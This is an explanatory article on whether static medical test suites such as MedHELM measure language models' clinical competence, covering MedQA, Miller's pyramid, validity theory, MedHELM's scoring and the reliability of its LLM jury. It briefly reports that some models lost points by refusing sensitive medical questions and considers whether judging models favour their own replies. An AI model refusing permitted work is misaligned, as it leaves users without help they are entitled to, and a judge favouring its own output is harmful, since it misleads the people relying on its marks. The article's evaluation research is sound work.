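# Do static test suites such as MedHELM measure the clinical competence of language models?

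## What is a medical test suite, and what does clinical competence mean?

A medical test suite is a collection of tests that researchers run on a language model to see how well it handles medical tasks. A language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that has learned from a large body of writing to predict what text comes next, and it can reply to a user's question or document. Clinicians use these models to draft notes and review records, and patients ask them about symptoms. Until someone has observed a new model in a clinic, test scores are often the main evidence about it, and people readily take a high score as a sign of clinical competence. MedHELM, from Stanford University, is one of the best-known suites.

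A test suite is made up of benchmarks. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a fixed set of tasks with a scoring procedure. Because the tasks and scoring stay the same, anyone can compare a new model's score with those of older models. Most medical benchmarks are also static, meaning the model gets all its input at once, a scorer marks the reply, and nothing the model does changes what comes next.

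For example, in one question from MedQA, a widely used benchmark of exam questions, a 27-year-old man comes to urgent care with pain on urination that began three days ago. He and his girlfriend use condoms, but he had unprotected sex with another woman on a recent trip to Cancun. His physical examination is normal. His urine contains white blood cells and an enzyme they release, but no blood, and a culture grows no bacteria. The test-taker has to pick the most likely cause from four options: *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, the tuberculosis bacterium or the syphilis bacterium. The gold answer, which is the reference answer the scorer checks replies against, is chlamydia. A model gets one point for picking it and none for any other option, and the benchmark score is the percentage of questions it gets right.

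Doctors call a short written case like this a vignette. Much of the doctor's work is already done before the test-taker reads it. A clinician thought to ask about travel, got an awkward admission out of the patient, examined him and ordered the right urine tests. The question writer then cut nearly everything irrelevant but kept the mother's rheumatoid arthritis, presumably to make lupus a tempting answer. The test-taker still has to recognise the pattern and choose an answer.

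### From exam questions to suites

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, which contains 12,723 English questions from real and mock versions of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the exams doctors take to qualify for practice in the US. It also includes sets of questions in Chinese. Some questions ask for a single fact, such as which symptom belongs to schizophrenia. Others describe a patient and ask for the diagnosis, the next test or the best treatment. Two doctors reviewed a sample of 100 questions and judged that 18 standard textbooks held enough information to answer 88 of them. The best system Jin and colleagues tested scored 36.7% on the English questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%.

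Scores then rose fast. In December 2022, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) reported 67.6% for Flan-PaLM, a Google model. By May 2023, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reported 86.5% for its successor, Med-PaLM 2. Both models are long out of date, and Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond English Benchmarks* that exam questions are a less demanding test for newer reasoning models.

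The 2022 work also widened testing with MultiMedQA, which combined MedQA with five other existing question sets and one new one. The added sets included Indian medical entrance exams, yes-or-no questions about research abstracts, and 3,375 health questions that the public commonly searches for online. Multiple-choice scoring does not work for questions like these online searches, so clinicians rated a sample of the longer answers for accuracy, completeness and possible harm. Singhal and colleagues conceded that even MultiMedQA covered only part of medical knowledge.

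Every item in MultiMedQA is still a question with an answer. Much of a doctor's day is spent on other work, such as writing notes, and the next generation of suites was designed to cover it. MedHELM, for example, organises its benchmarks around 121 clinical tasks, from decision support to administration. McKinney and colleagues value such suites for their breadth but warn that an overall score can hide large differences between tasks, and that the tasks together may still not resemble a whole clinical workflow. Exam questions also remain in use. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% tested models on benchmarks made from medical exams, most often MedQA.

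### How doctors are judged

Medical educators have argued for decades about what makes a doctor competent and how to test for it. *Defining and Assessing Professional Competence* (Epstein and Hundert, 2002) gives a much-used definition, which describes competence as the habitual use of knowledge, reasoning, communication, technical skill, emotions and values in daily practice, for the benefit of patients and the community. In the paper's example, a student who can take a history, suture well, name the parts of the bile ducts and draw the chemical pathway that makes bilirubin may still fail to diagnose and manage a patient with gallstones, because that requires putting all of it together.

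Epstein and Hundert add that competence depends on the setting. They imagine two 52-year-old women with similar chest pain. One is a well-insured business executive in an emergency department, and the other is homeless, uninsured and seen occasionally at an inner-city clinic. The same facts about the heart apply to both, but caring for them takes different skills. Clinical competence in this sense means being able to care for patients safely and well, which requires more than knowing medical facts.

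*The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (Miller, 1990) proposed the four-level pyramid that is usually used to sort tests of competence. According to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016), Miller started from the view that no single method could capture medical practice, so each level needs its own. The table lists the usual tests for each level and shows, with hypothetical examples, how an examiner might use the case of the man with painful urination.

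| Level | What the candidate has to do | Usual test | The same patient at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | Recall facts | Written exam | Name the bacteria that commonly infect the male urethra |
| Knows how | Apply facts to a described case | Case questions | Read the vignette and choose the cause |
| Shows how | Carry out the task under test conditions | OSCE, with actors playing patients | Interview an actor and think to ask about the trip |
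| Does | Carry it out in ordinary practice | Observation at work, review of records | Treat such patients in clinic while a supervisor watches |

*The assessment of professional competence* (van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues, 2010) reviewed research on human candidates and found that what a test measures depends mostly on the task it sets and much less on the form of the answer. For instance, results from elaborate written patient scenarios correlated strongly with those from multiple-choice questions. By that reasoning, a MedQA vignette tests "knows how", which is above the bottom level, even though the answer is a single letter. Replacing its four options with a free-text box would probably not move the test up a level.

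The OSCE (Objective Structured Clinical Examination) tests "shows how". Candidates move through timed stations, where they may take a history from a standardised patient, an actor trained to present a case the same way each time, or examine someone or plan treatment. An examiner fills in a checklist as they work. The actors are convincing enough that, in studies Epstein and Hundert cite, doctors spotted fewer than one in ten of those who turned up unannounced in community practices.

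At the top level, assessors judge a doctor's real work. *Work based assessment* (Norcini, 2003) lists the possible evidence: how patients fare, whether the doctor did the right things (such as regular foot checks for people with diabetes), how often the doctor has performed a procedure, and ratings by supervisors, colleagues and patients. All of it is hard to interpret. A patient's death may have more to do with the hospital or the severity of the illness than with one doctor, and van der Vleuten and colleagues note that supervisors tend to inflate marks to protect their relationship with a trainee. Norcini calls it a "sensible but still unproved assumption" that judging actual practice gives a truer picture than a test does.

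This research found that a candidate's performance on one case poorly predicts performance on the next, even within the same field of medicine. Van der Vleuten and colleagues estimate that human candidates need at least three to four hours of testing for their scores to be even minimally reliable. A language model can answer thousands of items in that time, so a suite can sample far more cases than any exam for people, which makes its score more reliable. But the score still applies only to the level of the pyramid that the cases test.

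### What makes a score valid

A test is valid if it measures what people say it measures. Psychologists developed the vocabulary for validity in the 1950s, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) distinguished several kinds of evidence for it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

Criterion validity is the degree to which scores track or predict some outcome outside the test. Medical licensing has unusually good evidence of this kind. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared newly trained doctors' exam scores and training ratings with their hospital patients' outcomes, using data on 6,898 doctors and 455,120 hospital stays. According to ABIM's *Certification exam scores for new doctors are associated with fewer deaths*, a notice from the board that sets the exam, patients whose doctor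 had scored in the top quarter had an 8% lower risk of dying within seven days of admission than patients whose doctor had scored in the bottom quarter. The training ratings showed no such link. In this case, a written exam predicted outcomes better than judgements made on the ward, so a test higher up the pyramid is not always the better one.

A second study found a similar pattern for the USMLE. Across nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania, higher scores were associated with lower mortality and shorter stays, according to a summary in the Journal of Medical Regulation's *Assessment Briefs*. The USMLE programme takes this as support for the exam. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), from a blog critical of the study, raises objections and points out that the researchers work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps to run the exam. Both studies are observational,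 so neither can show that the knowledge tested kept patients alive.

Content validity is how well a test's items represent the whole field of work they stand for. Cronbach and Meehl say the tester should first define that field and then sample from it systematically. Souza and colleagues, who present a benchmark built from Brazilian case reports, stress that countries differ in which diseases are common, which tests a doctor can order and which guidelines apply. An exam that represents American practice well could therefore have poor content validity for a clinic in Brazil if it hardly covered leprosy or Chagas disease.

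Construct validity matters when a test is supposed to measure something that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or diagnostic reasoning. Researchers have to ask what makes some people score higher than others, and check whether the scores behave as the theory predicts. *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019) describes an example from medicine. Many schools use the OSCE to assess diagnostic reasoning. If it measures that, students who reason well should score well, but in a study of 65 fourth-year students, OSCE scores did not correlate with separate measures of diagnostic reasoning or accuracy. The study was small and took place at one school. Witheridge and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the scores did not correlate because an examiner with a checklist sees which questions a student asks but cannot see why.

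Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, later combined all of this into one idea, that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. The same exam can support one conclusion but not another, and a conclusion that holds for one group of test-takers may not hold for a different group. Messick also named the two main ways an interpretation can go wrong. The test may leave out important parts of the ability, or something unrelated to the ability may raise or lower scores, as when a musician in a sight-reading exam already knows the piece.

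### Exams for people and exams for models

Both problems are more serious when the test-taker is a language model. Jin and colleagues took the MedQA questions from free websites, so developers may well have trained later models on text that included them. Researchers call this contamination, and a model trained this way is much like the musician who already knows the piece.

The narrowness of exams matters more for models than for doctors, because doctors are also trained and supervised. A medical student who sits a licensing exam has spent years in lectures and on wards, talking to patients while more senior doctors watched. After passing, the new doctor works under supervision for years more, and supervisors widen the doctor's responsibilities as they come to trust the doctor's work. In *Entrustment Decision Making*, Ten Cate, Carraccio and colleagues (2021) extend Miller's pyramid to these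 decisions about trust. The exam therefore only has to sample knowledge, since the doctor's other skills are developed and checked during training and supervision. Someone who can answer the question about the man with painful urination has almost certainly also learned to ask a patient about recent sexual partners, because medical school teaches both. A model's correct answer doesn't guarantee that it would ask a patient the same thing. Alaa and colleagues argue on similar grounds that there is no compelling reason to assume that licensing exams work for models as they do for people.

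The hospital study by Gray and colleagues gives some support to exam scores. Among doctors who had completed a residency, the years of supervised hospital work that follow medical school, those who knew more tended to have patients who did better. Because every doctor in the study had this training, the result doesn't establish what a high score means for a test-taker without it.

Two models can have almost the same exam score and differ greatly in how safely they answer a patient's question. In 2022, Google's Flan-PaLM had the best results of any model on MedQA's exam questions, yet clinicians judged that 29.7% of its longer answers to health questions could lead to harm. Singhal and colleagues then adjusted the model with a small number of example answers and called the result Med-PaLM. The share of potentially harmful answers fell to 5.8%, close to the 6.5% for answers that clinicians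 had written, but Med-PaLM's MedQA score of 67.2% was almost exactly the same as Flan-PaLM's. These were pilot ratings of models that are now four years old, so they are weak evidence about the quality of current ones.

Suites of clinical tasks are a response to this problem, since they test some of the other abilities directly. In a static test, however, the model works from material that someone else has gathered, and no patient is treated based on its reply. So although drafting a clinical note or answering a patient's message resembles a doctor's daily work, it is unclear whether a score on such tasks is evidence of competence near the top of Miller's pyramid or only at a lower level.

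## How does MedHELM turn medical work into scores?

Researchers at Stanford University and Microsoft built MedHELM by listing the tasks that make up medical work, finding or making benchmarks for each part, and combining models' results into a ranking. They took the method from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a general suite that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released in 2022.

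MedHELM's first release, in February 2025, compared six models on 31 datasets, according to Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025). A preprint by Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) covered nine models and 35 benchmarks. Their journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), covers the same nine models but has 37 benchmarks.

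The MedHELM team was responding to an earlier review of published evaluations, which found that only 5% used real patient records and that 64% focused on licensing exams and diagnosis.

### Listing the work

MedHELM's list of tasks has three levels. A category, such as clinical decision support, contains subcategories, such as supporting diagnostic decisions. Each subcategory contains tasks, such as generating a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.

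Bedi and colleagues took their starting tasks from the same review of published language model evaluations. They worked with one clinician to organize these into 98 tasks, 21 subcategories and 5 categories. Nobody checked the list against a record of how clinicians spend their day.

The team then surveyed 29 practising clinicians from 14 specialties and 4 institutions. Stanford HAI adds that they came from Stanford's own hospital system and from the former trainees of a master's programme in clinical informatics, so they probably knew more about health software than most doctors do. The clinicians did two things:

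- They assigned each of the 21 subcategories to one of the 5 categories. Their choices matched the researchers' 96.7% of the time.
- They rated how completely the list covered routine medical tasks, from 1 (very few) to 5 (all of them). The average was 4.21. They also left 107 comments, which led the team to expand the list to 22 subcategories and 121 tasks.

This is reasonable evidence that the labels are clear and that the list has no obvious gaps. The sorting was easy, though, because many of the names make the right category obvious. For example, "Documenting patient visits" can hardly belong anywhere except under clinical note generation. Another limitation is that the clinicians rated the draft, and Bedi and colleagues report no second rating of the longer list.

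More importantly, the clinicians judged a list of headings. The researchers did not ask them which tasks are most common or most dangerous to get wrong, or whether someone who does a task well in practice would score well on the benchmark for it. The survey therefore gives some support to the list's content validity, but no evidence that the scores reflect skill.

### Matching benchmarks to the list

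The team next looked for at least one benchmark for each subcategory and ended up with 37. Nineteen already existed, including MedQA. The team made five more by adding prompts and metrics to collections of medical text not previously used to test language models. The remaining 13 are new, and 12 draw on electronic health records (EHRs). Most of the new data come from Stanford's hospital system, but one set contains counselling conversations from India and another has care plans from Nigeria.

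Anyone can download 16 of the datasets, and researchers can apply for access to another seven. The remaining 14 are private, which protects patients and keeps the items out of models' training data, but outsiders cannot check the results. A developer who wants a score on the private datasets has to submit a model for the Stanford team to run. The team used at most about 1,000 items from each dataset, roughly 24,000 in all.

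Bedi and colleagues say that MedHELM fully covers their taxonomy, meaning that every subcategory has at least one benchmark. But there are 37 benchmarks for 121 tasks, so many tasks have none. A benchmark can also be only loosely related to its subcategory. "Scheduling resources and staff" contains five tasks: scheduling staff, managing inventory, managing equipment, coordinating facilities and monitoring the institution's performance. Its only benchmark, HospiceReferral, tests whether a model can identify from a note if a seriously ill patient is eligible for hospice care. This is sensible to test, but a high score is very weak evidence that a model could draw up a staff rota.

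"Recording research processes" has a similar problem. Its tasks include help with grant applications and study protocols, but in its only benchmark, models judge whether a patient's notes show a further bone marrow transplant.

Coverage is also uneven. Fifteen of the 22 subcategories have a single benchmark, while "providing clinical knowledge support" has seven. Four of those seven consist of multiple-choice exam questions, so the exams that MedHELM was meant to move beyond still make up about a ninth of its benchmarks.

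### Turning a dataset into a benchmark

MedHELM turns a dataset into a benchmark by specifying a context (the material the model reads), a prompt (the instruction), a metric (the scoring rule) and, in most cases, a gold answer. The table shows these parts for two benchmarks, HeadQA and MedDialog.

| Part | HeadQA | MedDialog |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A 6-year-old boy has diarrhoea and abdominal pain, and his stool contains a packet of parasite eggs in a transparent membrane. Four drugs are listed as possible treatments. | A patient asks online whether blood can transmit rabies, and a doctor replies. |
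| Prompt | Give only the letter of the correct option. | Summarise the conversation in one sentence. |
| Metric | Exact match | Jury score |
| Gold answer | A (praziquantel) | "Can rabies be transferred through blood?" |

HeadQA works like the MedQA question about the man with painful urination. In MedDialog, which looks closer to a doctor's daily work, the model summarises a finished exchange between a patient and a doctor. MedHELM files this under "patient–provider messaging", a subcategory whose tasks include spotting urgent messages and drafting replies, although the model does neither here. The gold answer repeats the patient's question and leaves out the doctor's advice not to worry.

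Hospitals can build their own benchmarks in the same way. According to CRFM's *MedHELM* documentation, this takes three files: a prompt with blanks, a spreadsheet whose rows fill the blanks, and a settings file that names the metric. Each row produces a separate item, so any benchmark made this way is a static test.

Gold answers taken from real records can suit a test poorly, because clinicians did not write them for that purpose. In the published example from one benchmark, the model is given the notes from a one-year-old's check-up and asked for a treatment plan, but the gold answer is a single order for a blood lead test. In another benchmark, which asks for summaries of radiology reports, some gold answers contain facts from the patient's record that the model was not given. Bedi and colleagues used a language model to flag such answers and found that removing them did not change the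 models' rankings.

### Scoring a reply

Twenty of the 37 benchmarks use exact match, which gives a point only if the reply is identical to the gold answer. MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculation, uses a similar rule that requires an exact answer for whole-number scores and categories but accepts a range for continuous quantities.

In one MedCalc-Bench item, the model has to calculate a 70-year-old man's HAS-BLED score, which estimates the risk of serious bleeding. The right answer is 4, with one point each for his age, uncontrolled blood pressure, unstable clotting tests and an earlier major bleed. In the first release, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 4 and was marked correct. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 3 and scored zero, the same score it would have received for answering 40 or declining to answer.

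Exact match takes little computation and no judgement to score, but it also penalises models for things unrelated to medicine. Stanford HAI reports that some models in the first release scored poorly because they refused sensitive questions or wrote an explanation where the prompt asked for a letter. In what looks like an extreme case from the journal paper, a small Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-mini, scored 0 on MedHallu, whose 1,000 items ask whether a statement is factual or made up. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so the zero almost certainly means that the model gave its answers in the wrong form, which is the kind of distortion Messick warned about.

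Four other kinds of reply need their own rules:

- **Billing codes.** A hospital stay usually has several codes, so the metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's codes that are right) with recall (the share of the right codes that the model found). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose the gold answer has two codes, and a model lists both of them plus a wrong one. Its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.8.
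- **Database queries.** In EHRSQL, the model turns a question such as how many patients received a certain drug twice in the past year into SQL, a language for querying databases. The scorer runs the query and checks whether it returns the right result. The metric is called execution accuracy.
- **Errors in notes.** In Medec, the model has to say whether a note contains a medical error and, if so, correct it. The score depends only on whether the model was right that there was an error, so a bad correction costs nothing.
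- **Free text.** Thirteen benchmarks ask for a note, a summary, a plan or advice, and an LLM-jury marks the replies.

The jury consists of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model marks the reply from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the jury score is the mean of the nine marks. High marks for completeness and clarity can therefore offset a low mark for accuracy. For example, a largely wrong reply that every judge gives 2 for accuracy, 4 for completeness and 5 for clarity still scores 3.67 out of 5.

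All three judges are among the nine models that Bedi and colleagues ranked, so each scored some of its own responses. On a small sample, the jury agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

The jury also accounts for much of the cost of testing. By the paper's upper estimates, producing all of GPT-4o mini's replies cost $39, and having the jury mark the free-text replies cost $766. Testing a model on the whole suite cost between $805 and $1,850.

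### Combining the scores

Each model now has 37 scores, which the team first converts to a scale from 0 to 1. It then summarises them in two ways:

*Macro-average = sum of the model's benchmark scores ÷ number of benchmarks*

*Win rate = comparisons in which the model scores at least as high as its rival ÷ (number of benchmarks × number of rivals)*

The macro-average gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. MentalHealth, the set of counselling conversations, has 67 items and MedQA has 1,000, so one counselling reply affects the average about 15 times as much as one exam question.

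Three invented models on three invented benchmarks show how the two measures can disagree.

| Model | Note writing | Billing codes | Exam questions | Comparisons won | Win rate | Macro-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 of 6 | 0.00 | 0.57 |

Model A beats both rivals on notes and exam questions but only C on billing codes, so it wins five of its six comparisons. Its macro-average is (0.82 + 0.30 + 0.91) ÷ 3, or 0.68. A has the best win rate, but B has the best macro-average and is probably the model a hospital would want, since it scores twice as high on billing codes and only 0.01 lower on each of the other two tasks. The win rate doesn't reflect this because a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 0.30.

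A model's win rate also depends on which models it is compared with. Suppose C's billing score rises from 0.20 to 0.45 and its other scores stay the same. A now loses to C on billing, so A's win rate falls to 4 out of 6, the same as B's. If a fourth model with the same scores as the improved C then joins, B wins 7 of its 9 comparisons and A wins 6. B has overtaken A, although their answers and macro-averages have not changed.

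The published results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025:

| Model | Win rate | Macro-average |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.68 |

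The best models have win rates nearly three times as high as the worst, but macro-averages range only from 0.68 to 0.77. GPT-4o has a slightly higher macro-average than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but a lower win rate. Scores vary much more between benchmarks than between models. A typical model's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.20 across the suite.

The nine win rates average 0.50, as they would however good or bad the models were, because every win for one model is a loss for another, apart from ties. A hospital can therefore compare models by their win rates but can't judge from them whether any model is good enough to use.

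The choice of benchmarks also affects how models rank. In the 2025 preprint, DeepSeek R1 was alone in first place and o3-mini had a win rate of 0.64. The journal version adds two benchmarks, both in clinical decision support, and the two models are tied.

Bedi and colleagues calculated how large a gap between two models must be for a benchmark to detect it reliably. They write that this analysis confirmed that the differences between models are meaningful, but the detectable gap depends heavily on the number of items. If answers are marked right or wrong and exactly one of the two models is right on a quarter of the items, their formula gives a detectable gap of about 4 percentage points for a benchmark with 1,000 items. For N2C2-CT, which has 86 items and tests whether a model can match patients to clinical trials, it is about 15 points. Smaller gaps may be due to chance, but they still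 count as full wins.

The paper's comparison with general leaderboards can mislead because the leaderboards rank different sets of models. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, GPT-4o ranked 45th of 224 models, in the 80th percentile. On MedHELM it ranked 5th of 9, in the 56th percentile, but those nine were all leading models, a much tougher field. Bedi and colleagues take drops like this as evidence that general ability does not reliably predict medical ability. Among the six models for which the paper compares both rankings, GPT-4o came last on LM Arena and fifth on MedHELM, so it did slightly better on the medical tasks against the same rivals. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, fell from fourth of the six to last.

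### Results by type of work

The nine models did best at communicating with patients and writing notes, and worst at administration.

| Category | Tasks | Benchmarks | Benchmarks with a jury | Range of models' average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 28 | 8 | 5 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 19 | 6 | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 30 | 12 | 2 | 0.63–0.77 |
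| Medical research assistance | 25 | 6 | 0 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 19 | 5 | 0 | 0.53–0.63 |

Bedi and colleagues suggest that models are naturally good at free text, and that administrative work may involve data they never saw in training. Both explanations are plausible, but differences in marking may also explain the scores. The jury does most of the marking in the two highest-scoring categories, and it is generous at least on clarity, where each judge's average mark was between 4.7 and 5 out of 5. The score of 0.85 for note writing is an average of jury marks, while the score of 0.61 for administration is mostly a share of right answers. Because the two scores are in different units, they can't establish that models write notes better than they handle referrals.

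Comparisons within a single benchmark are safer. All nine models scored low on three benchmarks: 0.11 to 0.35 on the calculations in MedCalc-Bench, 0.07 to 0.32 on the database queries in EHRSQL, and 0.19 to 0.35 on billing codes. The category averages hide these low scores. For example, DeepSeek R1's 0.61 for administration combines 0.30 on billing codes with 0.90 on deciding whether patients qualify for a particular clinic. A hospital choosing software for either job would need the separate scores.

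Some scores are hard to interpret. In EHRSHOT, the model reads a patient's coded history and predicts, for instance, whether the patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. DeepSeek R1, joint first overall, scored 0.22 on these yes-or-no questions, far below what guessing would give. GPT-4o mini, seventh overall, had the best score, 0.91. One possible reason is that most of the correct answers are "no". A model that always answered "no" would then score very well without any predictive skill, while one that answered "yes" too often would score badly. If so, the benchmark needs a metric that accounts for how rare the events are.

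### The current leaderboard

The public leaderboard has changed since these nine models were evaluated. Release v4.0.0 covers 13 models, according to AIMS's *MedHELM EHRSQL*, one of a set of pages where a Stanford lab publishes item-by-item results. Good Judgment's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026), a question on a forecasting site, lists OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) as first on 5 February 2026 with a win rate of 0.703, and OpenAI's o4-mini (April 2025) as second with 0.697.

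GPT-5's win rate and the 0.66 of the top models in the paper come from comparisons with different sets of models, so the small gap doesn't show that GPT-5 is only slightly better. Both leading models are also more than a year old, so their ranking is a poor guide to the newest models.

AIMS classes MedQA as saturated in its *MedHELM MedQA*, but it has not given that label to EHRSQL, on which models have been weak, or to the exam questions in its *MedHELM Medbullets*. The MedHELM software reached version 0.8.0 in September 2026. Its developers are considering adding HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, to the suite, and are inviting hospitals to contribute private datasets.

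### What the designers say is missing

Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw firm conclusions about the 15 subcategories that have only one benchmark each, and that they did not compare the models with clinicians under the same conditions. Some of the original benchmark papers report human scores, but the people, tasks and marking differed too much for a fair comparison. We therefore can't tell from the suite whether a doctor would score higher or lower than a model that scored 0.77 for clinical decision support.

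The suite does not systematically test calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence. Calibration matters in a clinic because a doctor has to decide which of a model's answers to check. The suite also does not test whether a model hands a difficult case to a human when it should, which the team leaves to future work. Most of the current benchmarks could not easily measure this. When the prompt requires a single letter, a model has no way to refer the patient to a doctor without scoring zero, the same score as a confident wrong answer.

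MedHELM includes some safety tests, but in most of them the model looks for faults in text it did not write. In RaceBias, for example, the model reads an answer to a medical question and decides whether it contains harmful or inaccurate claims about race. A model could be good at spotting such claims and still make them in its own answers.

The designers also want more detailed marking of free text. The judges currently apply the same broad criteria to every item in a benchmark, so their instructions don't specify, for example, that a particular discharge note must mention a new allergy or a changed dose. The jury marks 13 benchmarks, but the designers have checked those marks against clinicians' on only two.

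## How well do automated graders judge free-text answers?

MedHELM uses a jury of three language models to grade free-text answers. The jury agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another, but neither level of agreement is high.

Bedi and colleagues picked grading models from three companies so that no single developer's habits would dominate. To save time, they did not have the models reason step by step before marking.

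### Checking the jury against clinicians

To test the jury, the team asked 20 clinicians to mark 56 replies on the jury's three criteria of accuracy, completeness and clarity. At least two clinicians marked each reply. Thirty-one replies were visit notes from ACI-Bench, and 25 were answers to patients' questions from MEDIQA.

The team measured agreement with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), on which 1 is perfect:

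*ICC = (MS between replies − MS error) ÷ MS between replies*

MS stands for mean square, a measure of variation. The first term is large when the raters agree that some replies are much better than others, and the error term is large when they disagree about which ones. Before calculating the ICC, the team rescaled each rater's marks to have the same average and spread. This keeps a rater's harshness from counting as disagreement, but it also means that the ICC cannot be used to tell whether the jury is too generous. Adding one point to every mark the jury gave would leave the ICC unchanged. The validation is therefore evidence about whether the jury ranks replies correctly, not about whether a score of 0.85 for note writing is deserved.

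The table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets for the jury and the clinicians.

| Replies | Jury | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Pairs of clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.474 (0.10–0.69) | 0.361 | 0.441 | 0.426 (0.30–0.59) |
| ACI-Bench (31) | 0.305 (0–0.67) | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.458 (0.20–0.95) |
| MEDIQA (25) | 0.625 (0.15–0.83) | 0.343 | 0.668 | 0.520 (0.50–0.53) |

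ROUGE-L and BERTScore are automatic measures that take little compute. ROUGE-L counts how many words a reply shares with the gold answer in the same order, and BERTScore compares the meanings of the words. Neither measures whether the medicine is right, yet ROUGE-L scores matched clinicians' ratings better than the jury's scores did on visit notes, and BERTScore was slightly better than the jury on patients' questions. The jury's scores were the closest match only when the two sets were pooled.

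The jury's lead over the clinicians also depends on pooling the two datasets. Averaging the datasets' ICCs, weighted by the number of replies, gives 0.45 for the jury and 0.49 for the clinicians. There are too few replies for any of these gaps to be reliable, and the interval for the jury's overall ICC runs from almost no agreement to fairly good agreement.

An ICC of this kind is also higher than the ordinary correlation, r, between the two sets of marks. If both sets have the same spread, the ICC equals 2r ÷ (1 + r). On that assumption, the jury's 0.474 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and the clinicians' 0.426 to about 0.27. The jury's marks therefore account for only about a tenth (0.31²) of the variation in the clinicians' average marks.

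Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury agrees with clinicians better than clinicians agree with each other, but the comparison favours the jury. They compared the jury's average score with the average of at least two clinicians, whereas the human baseline compares one clinician with another. Averages contain less random error, so they tend to agree better. The baseline is also noisy because it includes pairs of clinicians who had rated as few as two of the same replies.

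As a rough calculation, suppose two clinicians mark each reply, all clinicians are equally reliable, their errors are independent and their marks correlate at 0.27. One more clinician would then have an expected ICC of about 0.5 with the average of the first two, and the average of three more would reach about 0.64. On these assumptions, the jury is about as good as one extra clinician and clearly worse than a panel of three. It is still useful because it can mark thousands of replies, which clinicians rarely have time to do.

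### Would other judges give the same marks?

The journal paper *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* reports a test of seven jury line-ups. Their scores had an average correlation above 0.85, and all seven agreed on the best and worst models on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.

The paper describes the line-ups as all seven possible trios from a pool of judges, but no pool produces exactly seven trios, since four judges make four and five make ten. Three judges can form seven line-ups of one, two or three members, so the team may only have regrouped the original three. If so, we can learn little from the result about how an outside judge would mark. Either way, agreement among language models is weak evidence of accuracy, because they may make the same mistakes.

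The jurors also mark their own replies, so they might favour them. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, GPT-4o ranked anonymised replies from itself and two other models. Its ratings differed markedly from those of four medical professionals. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o could recognise its own output, but they did not establish this.

MedHELM's results show no obvious sign that the language models on its jury favour their own answers. In note writing, where the jury marks everything, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, neither of them jurors, tied for first with 0.85. Of the three jurors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.83, GPT-4o 0.80 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.76. The jurors may still have gained a little from marking themselves.

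More recent models also disagree when they act as judges. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mark the same replies using the same rubric, a written list of marking criteria. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini gave an average mark of 74%, as did the physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. On difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 gave the highest marks. A single correction for each judge's harshness would therefore not fix the problem, because that harshness changes with the cases.

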